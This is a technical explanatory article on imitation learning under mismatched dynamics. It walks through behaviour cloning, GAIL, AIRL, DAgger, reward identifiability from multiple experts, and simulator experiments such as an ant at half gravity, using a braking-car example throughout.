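# Must Expert Demonstrations Come from the Training Environment, and How Can a Simulator Be Checked?

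## Imitation learning and the assumption of a shared environment

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, acquires a skill from records of an expert performing it. The expert may be a human driver, a person who guides a robot's arm by hand, or an older control program. The records, called demonstrations, usually list the situations the expert met and the action the expert took in each. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, requires someone to define a numerical reward first. Imitation learning doesn't need one, which helps with skills that people can show more easily than they can specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from the 2026 robot learning survey *Physical AI*).

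The standard definition of imitation learning refers to a single environment. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an expert with a rule for choosing actions in the states of "the environment" and a learner that tries to approximate that rule. In practice, there are often three environments. The expert acts in a demonstration environment, the learner practises in a training environment, which is frequently a simulator, and the finished system runs in a deployment environment. Most theorems about imitation assume that all three are the same.

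### States, actions and dynamics

Theorists usually model an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction.) A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In imitation learning, the learner does not see the reward.

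One further quantity does much of the work in what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s)

An occupancy measure depends on the dynamics, P, as much as on the policy, because the dynamics help determine which states are visited. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the constraint that every occupancy measure must satisfy: the total weight on a state equals the weight from runs that start there plus the discounted weight that arrives through transitions under P. Within one environment, each measure that satisfies this constraint corresponds to exactly one policy. The constraint changes with P, so there may be no policy that can reproduce the expert's occupancy measure in the learner's environment.

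### A braking car

For example, a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The state is the distance to the obstacle and the speed, and the action is to brake fully or to drive on. The dynamics depend on one number, the friction coefficient f between tyre and road. A car that brakes as hard as the tyres allow stops in a distance of v²/(2fg), where v is its speed and g is 9.81 m/s².

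The expert drives at 20 m/s on a dry road with friction coefficient f = 0.8, where the stopping distance is 400/(2 × 0.8 × 9.81), or about 25.5 m. The expert brakes 30 m before the obstacle and stops with about 4.5 m to spare. The learner copies this rule exactly but drives on a wet road with f = 0.4, where the same car needs about 51 m to stop. After braking for 30 m, the square of its speed is 400 − 2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 30, or about 165, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h).

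The learned policy already copied the expert perfectly, so more demonstrations from the dry road, a bigger network, or a longer training run would have led to the same collision.

### Four ways to use a demonstration

**Behaviour cloning** treats the demonstrations as an ordinary data set for supervised learning. It fits a policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability, by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. Training requires no environment, and the next-state probabilities P do not appear in the formula. The assumption of a shared environment matters at deployment, because the fitted policy is worth following only if the same action in the same state still has the same effect. Burnwal and colleagues require the expert and learner to have identical action spaces and identical next-state probabilities for every feasible state-action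 pair. This is stricter than necessary for a perfect copy, which reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly if the two environments have the same distribution of starting states and the same next-state probabilities for the pairs the expert visits. For example, a simulator with unrealistic physics for reversing at speed does not affect a car that never reverses. An imperfect copy strays outside the pairs the expert visits, so the simulator's physics matters there too.

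**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers the reward the expert is pursuing, then finds a policy that earns it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as asking why the expert acts rather than how, and they expect it to generalise better when the dynamics change. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the problem has no unique answer. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formulates the procedure as a game in which one side picks the reward that most separates expert from learner, and the other picks the policy that narrows the gap. This explicitly requires a training environment in which to practise the policy. Inferring the reward also depends, less visibly, on assumptions about the demonstration environment. For example, braking at 30 m is evidence of a cautious driver if the road has a friction coefficient of 0.8, but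 an analyst who wrongly assumed 0.4 would have to conclude that the driver intended to crash.

**Adversarial imitation** skips the explicit reward and matches occupancy measures. Its best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. A classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, the learner receives a high reward wherever the classifier takes its pairs for the expert's, and the two take turns improving. In the form that Burnwal and colleagues give, the reward is log c − log(1 − c), where c is the classifier's estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. The learner generates its pairs by acting in the training environment, and this practice can partly stand in for demonstrations: *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) contains a proof that it helps when demonstrations are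 scarce. But the classifier picks up every difference between the two sets of pairs, including those that come from physics. To stop in time at f = 0.4, a car must be down to about 15.3 m/s when it is 30 m from the obstacle. The expert was still doing 20 m/s there. Every safe course on the wet road therefore runs through states that no demonstration contains, and GAIL penalises the learner for entering them. (Experimenters who alter a simulator's physics run into the same difficulty.)

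**State-only imitation**, or learning from observation, ignores the expert's actions and matches only the expert's states or the transitions between them. It can therefore use sources such as video, where the actions weren't recorded. It also relaxes the requirement for shared dynamics, and Burnwal and colleagues list transfer between agents with different dynamics as one of its advantages. Suppose the learner's car has the same tyres on the same road, but its brake pedal needs twice the pressure. If the learner copies the expert's pedal pressure, it will brake too weakly, but if it matches the expert's speeds, it will learn to press harder. The method still assumes that the learner can reach the expert's states and that those states are good for it to be in. The second assumption is false on the wet road, where 20 m/s at 30 m is fatal whatever the driver does next.

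### Errors that arise inside one environment

The wet-road problem is easy to confuse with a much older one, imperfect imitation, which appears even when the expert and learner share the car, the road and the weather. On the dry road, the expert stops with 4.5 m to spare. At 20 m/s, a learner that brakes a quarter of a second later than the expert uses up that margin and also hits the obstacle. Better data would correct this error in the learner's imitation.

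This problem is generally called covariate shift. The states the learner meets differ from those in the demonstrations because the learner's own actions affect which states it meets. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light from records in which the previous action, brake or throttle, almost perfectly predicts the current one. The learner comes to rely on that regularity, and its policy looks excellent on held-out demonstrations. But once it brakes by mistake while driving, that mistake becomes its next input, and it keeps braking.

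Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can grow. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let the learner disagree with the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Then the learner's expected total cost J satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and after that mistake it may be in states no demonstration covers, where it can incur the full cost for up to T further steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth, and they cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. By that example's formula, a predictor that errs 1 per cent of the time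 when given the correct previous output makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to rely on its own.

The remedy Ross and colleagues propose in the same paper is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets it act, and records the states it reaches. The expert then supplies the right action for each of those states, and DAgger adds the answers to the data, retrains on everything, and repeats. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error on the states that the learner itself visits and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If the expert cannot recover, as with late braking, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

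DAgger requires the expert to label states from the learner's environment, a requirement that its linear bound does not show. If the learner drives on the wet road and the expert knows it, the new labels will call for earlier braking, which removes the mismatch. But if the expert sees only distance and speed and assumes the road is dry, the expert will confidently give wrong labels.

Querying an expert repeatedly is expensive, and for fast physical tasks often impossible. Spencer and colleagues therefore ask when stored demonstrations are enough, and sort problems into three regimes. In the Easy regime, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, so enough data drives ε to zero and behaviour cloning succeeds. In the Hard regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, and the expert never visits some states that the learner will reach. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable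 without further access to the expert. The Goldilocks regime lies between these two. The learner cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Behaviour cloning then falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. Spencer and colleagues remove the factor C with a method that runs the learner in a simulator, estimates the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's for each state, and gives more weight to demonstrations from states where that ratio is high. The resulting bound is Tu(ε + δ), where δ is the error in the estimated ratios.

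They suspect that many practical problems belong in the middle regime, but their experiments mostly show that many benchmarks do not. With 25 expert trajectories, behaviour cloning scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 4,605 against 4,487 on a simulated running cheetah. It fell clearly short on a four-legged "ant", scoring 3,353 against 4,186, and its results there varied very widely between runs. Standard benchmarks of this kind are a poor test of whether a method can cope with compounding error.

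Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound describes the worst case for a given error rate per step, and more recent theory shows that behaviour cloning can do better. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total cost of a run stays bounded. Goel, Pei and Wang build on that result in *Learning When to Stop* (2026). Task length still matters in other settings. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on it where the learner's policy class could not represent the expert, and suggests that this misfit, more than a shortage of data, may make errors compound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with a noisy expert the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to the length of the task, even if the learner can keep querying the expert. For continuous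 control, which includes most of robotics and all of driving, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors grow exponentially in some problems and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this.

### When the environments differ

All of these results, encouraging and discouraging, assume that the demonstrations and deployment share the same dynamics P. Goel and colleagues point out that when the dynamics differ, the guarantees for behaviour cloning can become vacuous, even with infinite data. They propose letting the learner stop. It receives full demonstrations from one environment and, from the other, only the states that the same expert passed through. It then selects a small set of policies that all agree with the demonstrations, follows one of them, and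 halts at the first state where another policy in the set would act differently. Their example is a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over when it meets a blizzard.

The blizzard is an easy case because the car can see it. Suppose instead that the state contains only distance and speed, as in the braking example. The learner approaches at 20 m/s, exactly as in the demonstrations, and every policy that fits the data keeps driving. At 51 m it passes the last point at which braking could prevent a crash, but its state still matches the demonstrations. The first unfamiliar state comes only after it brakes at 30 m and slows too little. Unfamiliar states are therefore a useful warning of changed dynamics only if they appear early enough for the learner to recover. The guarantee does not rule out this crash, because it compares the learner with the expert's own policy in the new environment,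 and that policy also brakes at 30 m and crashes.

A simulator can introduce differences in dynamics in more than one way, depending on who uses it. Often the expert acts in reality and the learner practises in a simulator, because a partly trained car would be dangerous on a public road. Spencer and colleagues assume this set-up, with stored demonstrations and a high-fidelity simulator, and note that GAIL has the same requirements. The demonstration and deployment environments then usually match, and only the training environment differs. Behaviour cloning, which ignores the simulator, would therefore face covariate shift but no difference in dynamics. Using the simulator protects against covariate shift but risks introducing a difference in dynamics, so whether it helps overall depends on how accurate it is.

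The expert may also act in a simulator while the learner will operate in the real world. Simulated demonstrations are cheap and safe, and a simulated expert can use information that no real sensor provides. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention legged robots that learn from such experts. If training also takes place in the simulator, the demonstration and training environments match, every test during development goes well, and the difference between the simulator and reality first appears on the real machine.

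When the expert and the learner act in different simulators, the purpose is usually research. An experimenter can set the friction to 0.8 for the expert and 0.4 for the learner, knows exactly what changed, and can measure the resulting loss in performance. However, the experiment covers only differences the experimenter thought of.

The type of difference between the expert and the learner matters as much as where each of them acts. In a dynamics mismatch, the same action in the same state has different results. This can happen even without a simulator. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a falling battery charge, a heavier load and a slippery surface as causes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add wear and manufacturing variation. Even demonstrations recorded on a robot of the same make and model may therefore not fit the robot that learns from them. In an observation mismatch,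 the physics may be identical, but the expert perceives something the learner cannot. For example, a human driver understands a hand gesture at a junction, and a person inserting a peg feels the edge of the hole. The demonstrations then contain actions whose reasons are missing from the learner's input.

The remaining possibility is that the expert behaves differently in the simulator. A driver who feels no deceleration and cannot be hurt in a crash may brake later than on a road. Accurate records of that driving would then be misleading about what the driver would do elsewhere, even if the simulated physics is flawless. Goel and colleagues address a version of this problem by extending their method to experts whose policies differ between the two environments, with guarantees that weaken as the difference grows.

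These distinctions depend on what the state includes. Suppose the same careful driver brakes at 30 m on the dry road and at 56 m on the wet one. If the log records only distance and speed, the driver will appear to follow two different policies, and an analyst may well conclude that the expert's behaviour changed. If the log also includes friction, both actions fit a single policy that responds sensibly to the road. If the learner cannot sense friction, the problem is then an observation mismatch. Determining whether demonstrations from one environment will work in another therefore requires first establishing what the records omit.

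## Inferring the expert's goal and carrying it to another environment

Records of driving also omit the driver's reasons, which may still apply when the road changes. On the wet road the right braking point moves from 30 m to more than 51 m, but the aim of stopping short of the obstacle stays the same. A learner that had inferred this aim from dry-road demonstrations could practise on the wet road and work out the new braking point. This is the main argument for inverse reinforcement learning over copying, and economists made it earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift whenever policy does, so rules fitted to past behaviour cannot forecast the effect of a new policy. Predicting how traders will respond to a new transaction tax, for example, requires knowing what they want.

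The argument assumes that the learner infers the right reward. But rewards that lead to the same behavior in the expert's environment can lead to opposite actions in another.

### Why a shaped reward fails under new dynamics

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described the most important family of interchangeable rewards. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, the amount added on entering each state is subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

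The cancellation works under any dynamics, provided that the payment depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But an inferred reward is often a function of state and action alone. The payment then contains an average over next states, taken under the expert's dynamics:

r̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_expert[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here R is the true reward. In the learner's environment, the payments would cancel only if the average used the learner's dynamics. Adding and subtracting that average gives

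r̂(s, a) = { R(s, a) + γ E_learner[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) } + γ { E_expert[Φ(s′)] − E_learner[Φ(s′)] }

The first bracket is the true reward plus shaping that doesn't change the optimal policy. The second is a residue that acts as a real bonus or penalty on particular actions. Since the demonstrations don't limit Φ, the residue can be arbitrarily large.

In a two-state example, the braking car follows another vehicle and is either at a safe distance or too close at each step. The reward is 1 at a safe distance and 0 when too close, and braking subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. On the expert's dry road, braking always puts the car at a safe distance for the next step, and driving on always leaves it too close. On the learner's wet road, braking works only half the time. Let the potential be 0 at a safe distance and 1 when too close.

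| State and action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance, brake | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe distance, drive on | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Too close, brake | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Too close, drive on | 0.0 | −0.1 |

On the dry road, braking is better than driving on by 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 under the true reward. Under the inferred reward, the penalty for braking is 1.1, but a safe distance is worth 2 more than being too close, so the advantage of braking is again 0.9 × 2 − 1.1 = 0.7, and both rewards lead to the same driving. On the wet road, braking is still better under the true reward, by 0.45 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.25. Under the inferred reward, the figure is 0.45 × 2 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the learner never brakes. With a potential of k instead of 1, the wet-road figure becomes 0.25 − 0.45k, but the dry-road figure is 0.7 for every k, so no amount of dry-road data can reveal k.

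Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom one expert leaves. They assume that the expert maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Such an expert takes better actions more often but not always, so the frequencies carry information about how much better they are. (For an expert without this randomness, a constant reward would explain any behaviour.) Every reward consistent with the expert's policy π then has the form

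r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Whichever v the analyst picks becomes the value function, the total that the expert expects to collect from each state onwards. A reward over |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| unknowns, and the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, so |S| of them stay free. The data cannot separate a driver who enjoys braking from one who brakes for the sake of what follows.

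### A reward that depends only on the state

One remedy is to forbid the inferred reward from depending on actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around this restriction, known as AIRL. It starts from the same contest between classifier and policy as GAIL. GAIL's classifier cannot serve as a reward afterwards, since after perfect training it outputs 0.5 for every pair. AIRL instead gives the classifier a fixed form:

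D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, so training the classifier adjusts only g and h. The h terms have the same form as a shaping reward, so they absorb the shaping. The learner then discards h and optimises g in the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers the expert's value function, each up to a constant. If f can be any function of state and action, it converges instead to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Optimising that reward in another environment mostly reproduces the expert's old actions.

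The proof needs a condition on the expert's dynamics, which Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition holds if chains of links connect all the states. A shaping term can be mistaken for a state-only reward only if its average is the same for every action. The potential must then be equal across all the successors of a state, and the chains make it equal everywhere, which leaves only a harmless constant. Cao and colleagues found the condition insufficient on some readings, because an environment with a single action can satisfy it even though an expert with no choice reveals nothing about the reward. Their corrected version also requires the transitions to be deterministic, or the actions to be varied enough to tell all possible next states apart.

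Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to carry over to all dynamics. Their proof uses a three-state example in which two actions swap destinations, so a reward attached to the old action leads the agent to the wrong state. This rules out rewards that depend on the action, but not a shaping reward that depends on the state actually reached, which Ng and colleagues showed leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

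A state-only reward is also the wrong model for an expert who cares about the actions themselves. In the two-state example, it cannot represent the penalty for braking. Fitted to the dry-road preference of 0.7, it assigns value only to a safe distance, at about 0.78. This still leads to braking on the wet road, but it would also lead to braking on ice where the brakes work one time in ten, even though braking there has a negative net value under the true reward (0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11).

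Fu and colleagues tested transfer by inferring a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in an altered one. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a reward on states and actions did barely better than random choice. In a maze task, the experimenters moved a wall so that the demonstrated route was blocked. In another task they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had to move forwards. Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, two machine-compiled listings, reproduce the mean scores, where higher is better:

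| What the learner carries over | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, policy reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, but reached only 41 per cent of the score that the true reward produced. The failures of GAN-GCL, an earlier method that classifies whole trajectories, are weak evidence about shaping, because it also did poorly in the original environments.

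Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah with unaltered physics, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions but only 891.9 with a state-only reward, against 1,811.2 for the expert. Success in one altered maze also doesn't guarantee success in another. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists AIRL at 6 after transfer to a flipped maze and TRIRL, a method from May 2026, at 96, both on a normalised scale. This is weak evidence because a leaderboard entry doesn't show how each method was tuned.

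### Experts observed in two environments

The alternative is to leave the reward unrestricted and collect more informative demonstrations. With λ = 1, the two-state driver from before brakes 67 per cent of the time on the dry road and 56 per cent on the wet one, which correspond to preferences for braking of 0.7 and 0.25. Let D be the unknown value of a safe distance and c the unknown cost of braking. The dry road gives 0.9D − c = 0.7, and infinitely many pairs of D and c satisfy this equation. The wet road adds 0.45D − c = 0.25. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = 1 and then c = 0.2, the true values.

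Cao and colleagues proved in general that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their environments differ suitably. Each expert leaves a value function free, which gives 2|S| unknowns, and requiring both experts to yield the same reward supplies |S| × |A| equations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for this condition that a computer can run. The test stacks the matrices I − γT for every action, where T holds the transition probabilities, with one column block per environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The two-state roads pass, with rank 3. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. Even a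 single environment can be enough if the two experts discount the future at different rates.

Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards stay hidden, however many experts there are, in any environment containing a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather or a market shock. A driver may dislike rain, but since no action affects the rain, the dislike never shows in the driving, and a learner can drive perfectly without knowing about it. The unknown part of the reward therefore matters only if it could affect behaviour in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues also show that two experts suffice for a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would narrow the reward no further.

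Their experiments show how much weaker this requirement is. In a gridworld with 400 states and changing wind, the reward was never identifiable. But after four experts had demonstrated under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the inferred reward produced the optimal policy under an unseen pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, while full identification needs 799. Two experts were still enough to predict the optimal behaviour when random shocks to the firm's productivity had a standard deviation of 0.6, although the experts had been observed at standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04.

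All of this assumes that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, the reward can transfer badly even when the rank test passes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a two-state example. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect of size β. Any β above zero satisfies the rank test. But the true reward with its sign reversed also explains both experts almost perfectly, because neither expert had much influence over which state it reached. In a third environment where actions do matter, a learner that optimises the reversed reward loses about 4.81, roughly half of what was attainable.

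Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The reward changes that one expert's behaviour cannot reveal form a flat subspace, and each set of dynamics has its own. If two such subspaces lie almost on top of each other, a small error in estimating the experts' policies allows a large error in the reward. The relevant measure is the second principal angle θ₂ between them (the first is always zero, because a constant is invisible in every environment). If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, then in any environment whatever the learner loses at most

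ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For the two-state roads, θ₂ comes to about 18 degrees and the sine term multiplies the error by 42. If braking worked nine times in ten on the wet road instead of one in two, the angle would shrink to 3 degrees and the factor would grow to about 1,500. Two similar roads are barely better than one.

A gridworld experiment with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind supported the trend, as stronger wind widened the angle and improved transfer to new conditions. However, the theorem is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. For the usual entropy term, its constants include a factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward, H = 1/(1 − γ) and τ is the weight on randomness. With γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. It grows as τ shrinks and the expert becomes more consistent.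 A driver who brakes every time on both roads, for example, shows only that braking is better than not braking on each, not by how much.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider a single expert, whose inferred reward transfers approximately to environments close to the expert's own. The loss grows with the largest principal angle. Similarly, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano and colleagues, 2020) bounds the loss by the distance between the two environments' dynamics.

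The value of a second environment depends on the method. In behaviour cloning, wet-road demonstrations mixed into dry-road data degrade the training data unless the state records friction. In reward inference, they supply the missing equation, and they are more useful the more the roads differ. A simulator in which the experimenter can set the friction is a good way to produce them. The inference requires that the expert wants the same thing on both roads, that the analyst knows the dynamics of each, and that the expert adapts to the difference. If a driver mistakes the wet road for a dry one and brakes at the same point, the second equation is false. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert in a changing environment could replace two experts, provided that the expert adapts as conditions change.

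*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and selects the dynamics under which to observe the expert. It measures success by the worst loss across a set of environments and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which considerably reduces the number of unknowns. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, two experts were not enough to identify the reward, but restricting it to three features (sales, capital and investment) made it exactly identifiable from the same two experts.

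### Inference with the wrong dynamics

The formula for consistent rewards contains the expert's dynamics, so an analyst who gets them wrong infers the wrong reward even from perfect data. If the analyst picks the correct value function v but averages it over a faulty simulator, the inferred reward differs from the true one by

γ { E_true[v(s′)] − E_assumed[v(s′)] }

This is the same residue as in the shaping argument, with v in place of Φ. Suppose the driver demonstrated on a wet road and the analyst's simulator is dry. The observed preference for braking is 0.25. Even if the analyst correctly sets the penalty for braking at 0.2, the equation 0.9D − 0.2 = 0.25 gives D = 0.5, half the true value of a safe distance.

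Testing in the same simulator will not expose the mistake. A learner trained there on D = 0.5 brakes 56 per cent of the time, as often as the expert does, because the errors in the reward and the simulator cancel. They no longer cancel when the learner practises in a different environment. On a road where braking works 40 per cent of the time, braking is better by 0.16 under the true reward, but driving on is better by 0.02 under the inferred one.

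Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study mismatches between the analyst's model of how behaviour follows from reward and how it actually does. Wrong dynamics are one such mismatch. They seek necessary and sufficient conditions under which each standard model tolerates an error, and they note that the standard models are wrong in most applications. Real drivers do not choose actions with probability proportional to exponentiated value, so an analyst with a perfect simulator can still have the wrong model of the driver.

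Rolland and colleagues give a margin for checking whether a simulator's estimated dynamics are accurate enough for the rank test. Without such a margin, the test can pass by accident, because tiny estimation errors can raise a matrix's rank. The result is trustworthy if the matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled transitions, so halving it takes four times as much data from the environment where the expert acted.

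## Experiments on imitation under altered physics and observations

To measure how much an error in the physics harms a learner's performance, experimenters introduce the error themselves. They usually train an expert by reinforcement learning to control a simulated body, such as the four-legged ant, and record some of its runs. They then change one physical parameter of the simulator, such as gravity, and train an imitator on the recordings in the altered simulator. The imitator is not given the reward that trained the expert, typically a reward for moving forwards, but experimenters use this reward to score it.

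Fu and colleagues used a version of this design to test whether an inferred reward transfers to a new body. Most later experiments test whether a learner trained under new physics can still use the expert's recorded states.

### An ant in half gravity

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, gave early evidence that standard imitation methods work poorly when the learner's physics differ from the expert's. They trained a simulated ant to walk under normal gravity, then ran the same policy at half gravity, where the ant walked poorly. They also used recordings of the expert's states to train ants with GAIL, which rewards a learner for fooling a classifier that tries to tell it apart from the expert. The ant learned to walk when it trained at normal gravity but failed to learn at half gravity.

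I2L (indirect imitation learning) selects substitute demonstrations from the learner's attempts in its own simulator. It trains a network called the critic to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to states from a store of five past runs by the learner. Each new run is scored by the critic's average over its states, and it replaces the worst run in the store if it scores higher. I2L then uses AIRL to train the learner on the stored runs as if they were the expert's. Because the learner produced these runs itself, they include actions, and those actions work under the new physics. As better runs replace worse ones, the store moves closer to the expert's behaviour.

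An inequality justifies the detour. Let f be the function that AIRL fits to state-action pairs, ρ* the expert's occupancy measure and ρ̃ that of the stored runs. Then

E_ρ*[f] ≥ E_ρ̃[f] − L · W₁(ρ*, ρ̃)

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other, and L limits how steeply f can change. So if the stored runs and the expert's runs are close in this distance, a function that fits the stored runs must also fit the expert's. However, the recordings contain no expert actions, so the critic compares only states, and the inequality does not strictly cover the algorithm.

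In their main experiments, Gangwani and Peng used the ant, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. They changed one property at a time, halving gravity, doubling the body's density or tripling the friction in its joints. The learner received one recording of 1,000 expert states. For comparison, they ran GAIL-S, a form of GAIL that uses only states, and GAIfO, which matches pairs of successive states. The scores are averages over eight training runs.

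| Body | Expert | GAIL-S, same physics | GAIfO, same physics | I2L, same physics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 6,200 | 3,711 | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 3,700 | 2,130 | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 4,800 | 3,217 | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |
| Cheetah | 7,500 | 5,974 | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |

With unchanged physics, no method scored best on every task, and GAIL-S was the best of the three on the cheetah. At half gravity, GAIfO kept only 30 per cent of its cheetah score and 17 per cent of its ant score, while I2L kept 79 and 49 per cent. GAIfO did worse with doubled density, scoring −234 on the cheetah, 378 on the walker and 440 on the hopper. The same change reduced the cheetah scores of GAIL-S to 923 and I2L to 3,975. With tripled joint friction, GAIL-S scored 810 on the hopper, GAIfO 876 and I2L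 2,084.

Some changes did no harm. GAIfO scored slightly higher on the dense ant (3,667) than on the normal ant, and clearly higher on the walker with stiff joints (3,858) than on the normal walker. A parameter change can make a task easier or harder, so a raw score in the altered simulator doesn't show how much the mismatch reduced performance.

Gangwani and Peng also ran GAIL and AIRL in their original forms, which use the expert's actions as well as its states. Despite the extra information, both generally did worse than I2L, probably because the expert's actions no longer had the same effects.

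### A substitute expert

I2L depends on the learner happening to produce a run that resembles the expert's. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, build the substitute directly. They illustrate the problem with a square grid, which the expert crosses in diagonal steps while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every square the expert visited, but it can't reproduce any of the expert's steps. GAIfO may then offer no guidance, because its classifier labels every step as the learner's and gives them all equally low scores.

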